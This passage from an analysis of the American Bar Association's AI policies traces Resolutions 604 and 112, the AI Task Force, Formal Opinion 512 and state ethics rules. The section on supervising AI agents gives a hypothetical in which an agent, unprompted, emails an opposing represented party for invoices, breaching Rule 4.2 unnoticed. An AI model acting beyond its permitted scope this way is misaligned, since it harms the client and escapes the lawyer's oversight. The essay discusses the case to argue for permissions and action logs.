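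The Resolution could have been more specific without becoming dated. Thomson told the House that the Resolution specified "the essential information" needed at each stage, from design to use. But the Resolved text mentions only key decisions about data sets, procedures and outcomes, and the detailed list is in the Report. The headings on that list, such as data, testing and deployment, would suit almost any AI system, so the Task Force could have put them in the Resolution without narrowing it.

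The other speakers talked more about the legal profession than about liability. Laurel Bellows, a former ABA president, urged delegates to keep up with AI as part of their responsibility as lawyers, and called the measure a "prime example" of the House's impact on the world. Al Harvey, who wanted the ABA to have a say, talked about law professors struggling with students' use of ChatGPT and legal services organizations trying to use AI for clients. Neither ABA Journal nor the Federalist Society reported any objection to the reasonable-measures exception or any speech against the Resolution.

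The Tort, Trial & Insurance Practice Section, one of the four co-sponsors, includes lawyers who sue companies and lawyers who defend them. Both groups could probably accept an exception for reasonable measures.

The House adopted Resolution 604 unanimously, according to an ABA announcement that Legal News published that September. The resolution attracted little attention at the time, even within the ABA, whose news release on the day of the vote covered wildlife crime, guns on campus and Supreme Court ethics but didn't mention AI.

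## The AI Task Force and the fate of the resolutions to 2026

Six months after the House adopted Resolution 604, the ABA's new president, Mary Smith, created the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence (the AI Task Force). She launched it at the Annual Meeting in Denver in August 2023, and the press release came out on August 28, according to Legal Dive. ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips* reported that Lucy Thomson, who had helped develop Resolution 604, and her colleague Laura Possessky discussed the idea with Smith before Smith took office. They then spent several months working out who would join and what to study. A May 2023 date for the AI Task Force probably refers to those talks.

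### Where the agenda came from

Decent evidence suggests that Resolution 604 shaped the new group. In its announcement, published by Legal News, the ABA promised to "build upon" its earlier work on AI and cited only Resolution 604 as an example. Thomson became chair, and Weber (2023), in *ABA forms AI task force drawing on legal group's cybersecurity expertise*, stressed Thomson's role in founding the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, which had sponsored the resolution. Roland Trope, a contact for Resolution 604, was a vice chair by August 2024 and led the work on risk management, though ABA Journal hadn't named him among the vice chairs in September 2023.

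The Federalist Society's *ABA Creates Artificial Intelligence Task Force* goes further and presents the group as Smith's answer to Al Harvey, the delegate who wanted "a seat at the table" for the ABA. That is an outsider's interpretation, and the ABA Journal's account of how the group began doesn't mention Harvey's speech.

The leadership had just as many ties to the SciTech Section, which sponsored Resolution 112. Thomson and Cynthia Cwik, a vice chair, had both chaired the Section, and Possessky, another vice chair, was chairing it at the time. The Section had also co-sponsored Resolution 604. Some of the overlap may therefore exist simply because the same technology lawyers worked on each project.

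Similar wording is also weak evidence of a link between Resolution 604 and the AI Task Force. The Task Force's mission included offering insights on using AI in a "trustworthy and responsible manner", and the resolution's sponsors had used the same two adjectives, but the phrase was common by then. ABA Journal used it to describe NIST's risk framework, the subject of the Task Force's first webinar.

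The agenda itself is better evidence:

| Agenda item in 2023 | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Lawyers' work and ethical duties | Resolution 112 |
| Risk management | Partly both: Resolution 112 covers bias, and Resolution 604 expects reasonable measures against harm |
| AI governance | Mostly Resolution 604, with its guidelines for organizations and its appeal to lawmakers |
| Generative AI | Neither text |
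| Access to justice | Neither text, though a footnote in the Report on Resolution 604 suggested it for a future resolution |
| Legal education | Neither text |

Resolution 604 mentions intellectual property as something Developers may protect when they document their systems, whereas the 2023 announcement treats the use of AI to undermine intellectual property protections as a risk.

Smith attributed the creation of the AI Task Force mainly to generative AI. Her letter opening the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Report on the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law* (2024) recalled that ChatGPT had been released, that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam in early 2023, and that by June of that year a lawyer had been sanctioned for misusing generative AI. With those events in the news, the ABA would probably have set up a similar group even if the House had rejected Resolution 604.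 The resolution seems to have affected who ran the group more than what it studied.

### The two annual reports

The first report, from August 2024, is about 40 pages long and mentions Resolution 604 twice and Resolution 112 once. The chapter on risk calls the adoption of Resolution 604 "a significant step". The other two mentions are in a list of ABA policies near the end, which gives the wrong code for Resolution 112 (19A11 instead of 19A112).

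The report used neither text as a framework. The ethics chapter relies on the Model Rules. The governance overview draws on a book chapter that Cwik wrote with two co-authors. The principles that follow it include transparency, explainability and human responsibility for AI's effects. These resemble the guidelines in Resolution 604, but the report doesn't connect them to it.

The report is far more detailed than either resolution, but it isn't ABA policy. It carries a disclaimer that neither the House nor the Board of Governors had reviewed or approved its views.

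The chapter on courts shows a weakness of Resolution 112. By 2024, judges had issued dozens of standing orders on lawyers' use of AI, which the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence called inconsistent and often vague. The judges were addressing the issues, as the resolution urged, but the House had given them no common standard to follow.

Fuller advice for judges appeared later. The meeting papers in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on lawyers' ethics rules include guidelines on judges' own use of generative AI. The guidelines allow judges to consult AI-generated text but say they should never rely on it when drafting orders and decisions. They also include a warning that a search tool might show a judge information about a disputed property that neither side put in evidence. The guidelines are based on the rules of judicial conduct, which suit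 judges better than Resolution 112's phrase "in the practice of law".

The second annual report came out in December 2025. According to ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report*, the report covers the rule of law, the courts, legal education, risks, and ethics guidance from bar associations. The article doesn't mention either resolution, which is unsurprising in a short news item.

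### What Formal Opinion 512 added

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024, days before the AI Task Force's first report. The opinion overlaps with the five duties in the 2019 advice, but this isn't good evidence that Resolution 112 influenced the committee, because anyone applying the Model Rules to a new tool would probably start with those duties.

The most important addition is about honesty in court. Generative AI can invent cases that look real, so lawyers must check its citations and legal analysis before filing and correct any errors that reach the court.

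The AI Task Force made the same point and extended it to deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. If a client has used AI to fabricate a video, the lawyer must question its authenticity before offering it in court or in settlement talks. Lawyers also shouldn't use the existence of deepfakes to claim that genuine evidence is fake.

The Opinion is stricter on confidentiality than the published accounts of the 2019 advice, which focused on questions for vendors. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

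The Opinion is less strict about telling clients that a lawyer uses AI. According to Goldsmith's summary, the 2019 Report said lawyers should get a client's informed approval before using AI. The AI Task Force wrote that lawyers must explain to clients what technology they use. Under the Opinion, disclosure depends on the circumstances. For example, a lawyer must answer a client who asks, and should consult the client if the AI's output will influence an important decision in the case. This is close to the milder position in the SciTech Section's 2019 comments to NIST.

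The advice on fees is also more precise. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend five hours drafting a motion, for a fee of $2,000. With AI, she spends 15 minutes on instructions and an hour and 45 minutes checking and correcting the draft. If she bills by the hour, she can charge only for the two hours she worked, or $800.

The 2019 advice left open how much checking is enough. The Opinion gives a partial answer, that it depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer has tested a tool's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts and found them accurate, she may not need to read every remaining contract. But the committee didn't set an acceptable error rate.

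Bias is less prominent in the Opinion than in Resolution 112, which names it as one of its subjects. The Opinion has no separate section on bias, only a warning that biased training data can lead to discriminatory results.

### Little trace of Resolution 604

The sponsors of Resolution 604 hoped the ABA would use it in lobbying and court briefs. The fullest public account of the ABA's later lobbying on AI is ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*, which the association's Governmental Affairs Office wrote in 2026. The office listed Resolution 604 among the ABA's policies but didn't connect it to any bill, letter or brief. It didn't mention Resolution 112.

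ABA lobbyists may still have cited Resolution 604 in meetings or letters that the article doesn't cover. Most of the work the office described was teaching. In 2024, it helped the AI Task Force give members of Congress and their staffs an AI "crash course". In 2025, the AI Task Force and three other ABA groups, including the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force, held a webinar on deepfakes for congressional offices.

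The office's summary of Resolution 604 also makes the policy sound stronger than it is. It refers to "meaningful human authority and oversight", but the word "meaningful" isn't in the resolution.

Some later laws resemble Resolution 604. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered high-risk AI systems and required the companies that build or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination against consumers. Utah limited companies' ability to defend themselves against consumer protection claims by blaming generative AI. The AI Task Force described both laws in its first report without linking them to the ABA's guidelines.

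The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because reasonable care is a standard idea in American law and legislators could have found similar principles in work by NIST or the OECD. The European Union's AI Act also calls for human oversight and documentation, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, almost two years before the House voted on Resolution 604.

### Narrower policies from the House

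The House has adopted at least three more AI policies since 2023, and all of them deal with narrower problems:

- **Digital replicas (2025).** The ABA called for a federal law against using AI to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission.
- **Law schools (August 2025).** Resolution 505 urges law schools to set policies on students' use of generative AI, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House calls out law firm intimidation, supports the First Amendment*.
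- **Abuse involving students (February 2026).** Resolution 508 urges officials to prevent and reduce the dangers of generative AI and deepfakes in such abuse.

These policies supplement the earlier resolutions without replacing them. Resolution 505 addresses a concern about students and ChatGPT that Harvey raised in the debate on Resolution 604. Resolution 508 covers local and tribal officials, whom Resolution 604 left out. The American Bar Association's record of the February 2026 votes lists nine sponsors for Resolution 508, led by the civil rights section. Neither the SciTech Section nor the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force is among them.

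The ABA has relied on its adopted policies, including the one on digital replicas, to support the No Fakes Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill on such replicas. Senator Chris Coons's office quoted the ABA's praise for the sponsors' work when they publicized the bill in April 2025. The bill was in committee in both chambers when the lobbyists wrote their 2026 report.

The bill's liability test differs from the one in Resolution 604. Under the bill, people and companies would be liable for distributing a replica that they know the person depicted didn't authorize. If a video site posted a fake clip of a singer without checking where it came from, the site might not be liable under the bill, because it didn't know the clip was unauthorized. It could still be accountable under Resolution 604 if it used AI to make the clip and took no reasonable measures to prevent harm.

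The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, whereas Resolution 604 calls on states to write their own AI laws. The two positions are compatible if the ABA wants one national rule for replicas and state laws for other uses of AI. But lobbyists can support or oppose a specific bill, while Resolution 604 gives them only broad guidelines.

By 2026, the AI Task Force had finished its work, and the ABA had named its Center for Innovation the central source of AI guidance and expertise. Other groups still work on AI, including the ethics committee, which handles lawyers' duties. ABA Journal reported that the ABA expected updated guidance as AI tools developed. In Law360's *ABA Cyber Task Force Co-Chair Eyes AI Education Boost*, the incoming co-chair of the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force said her group was well placed to help lawyers protect client data and use AI tools effectively.

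### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using email, files or other software, without a person approving each step. In *Who supervises the system?*, a November column in ABA Journal, Meyers and Adler (2026) considered how lawyers should oversee such agents. They are the chairman and the AI governance director of the law firm Akerman.

AI agents make supervision harder because a lawyer can't judge their work from the final document alone. Suppose a firm asks an agent to collect invoices for a contract dispute, and the agent emails the other side's finance director for copies. The other side has its own lawyer, and Model Rule 4.2 generally bars lawyers from contacting a represented party about the case without the consent of that party's lawyer. The invoices are genuine and the file looks complete, so someone who checks only the file won't notice the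 problem.

The firm could have prevented this by blocking the agent from sending email without approval. It could also have kept a log of the agent's actions and had someone read it. Both steps fit the spirit of the resolutions, since Resolution 112 mentions "control and oversight" and Resolution 604 calls for operators to keep AI under human control. But neither text mentions permissions or logs of individual actions. The documentation guideline in Resolution 604 covers only key decisions, so a firm could record why it chose the agent and still not know whom the agent had emailed.

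A related problem arises with Rule 5.3, which requires a lawyer supervising nonlawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. Lawyers have read the rule as covering software since before 2019, but that reading is harder to apply to an agent that sends emails and files documents than to a search tool. The firm can't train or discipline the agent as it would a paralegal, so it has to rely on technical limits.

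State authorities have begun to respond. In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider addressing agents, according to the State Bar's *Agenda Item 6.3*. The July 2026 agenda of the Colorado Supreme Court's rules committee included a report from the Colorado Bar Association's AI task force. The task force noted that some solo practitioners without technical training were already building their own agents, and recommended extra scrutiny and technical controls for AI systems with high autonomy or broad permissions. This recommendation is more useful to a law firm than a general call for oversight because it bases the precautions on what an agent can do.

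### The call for national rules

In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee proposed adding a national AI framework to the Model Rules. The committee concluded that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

One argument for national rules is that states have started to adopt their own. In January 2026, Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific changes to its lawyer ethics rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). The changes are mild. They state that using AI doesn't reduce lawyers' responsibilities, and they list ten rules that AI may affect, including the one on bias.

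California has considered going further. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes six proposed changes, one of which would have managing lawyers set up procedures for their firms' use of AI. The drafters revised the proposals after public comments and approved a second round of comment in June, according to CWL's *Upcoming Events* (2026). New York chose to issue advice instead of new rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long and includes separate guidelines on bias and on AI recordings of conversations. A firm with offices in all three states could soon need a different AI policy for each.

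There is also a reasonable case against amending the Model Rules. The AI Task Force thought the existing rules were broad enough to allow responsible use of generative AI, even though they were not written with particular technologies in mind. Colorado's drafters similarly held that the rules apply whatever technology a lawyer uses, and they wanted to avoid amending the text each time AI changed. A detailed national rule written in 2023 about chatbots might have missed the main problems with AI agents.

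But some useful changes wouldn't go out of date quickly, because they wouldn't depend on a particular product. The ABA could make clear in Rule 5.3 that the duty to supervise covers software that acts on a lawyer's behalf. It could also add a comment saying that supervision may require limiting what the software can do, as well as checking its final output.

Amending the Model Rules would also do more for the aims of Resolution 112 than another resolution would. Colorado's experience supports this. When the state revised its comment on competence, it copied the ABA's wording on technology from the Model Rules. The Colorado Lawyer article, by three people involved in the process, traces the amendments to court cases about invented citations and doesn't mention either ABA resolution. A national framework would make little difference for Resolution 604, because the Model Rules govern lawyers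 and don't bind AI companies.

The ABA could have addressed AI in August 2026, when the House considered seven proposals to amend comments to the Model Rules. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reported that the House clarified the rules on client confidentiality and prosecutors' duties on the first day. Six of the proposals would have moved advice from older ethics opinions into the comments, but none mentioned AI or drew on Formal Opinion 512. The newest of those older opinions dated from 2022. If the ABA took the same four years with Formal Opinion 512, its advice would reach the comments in 2028.
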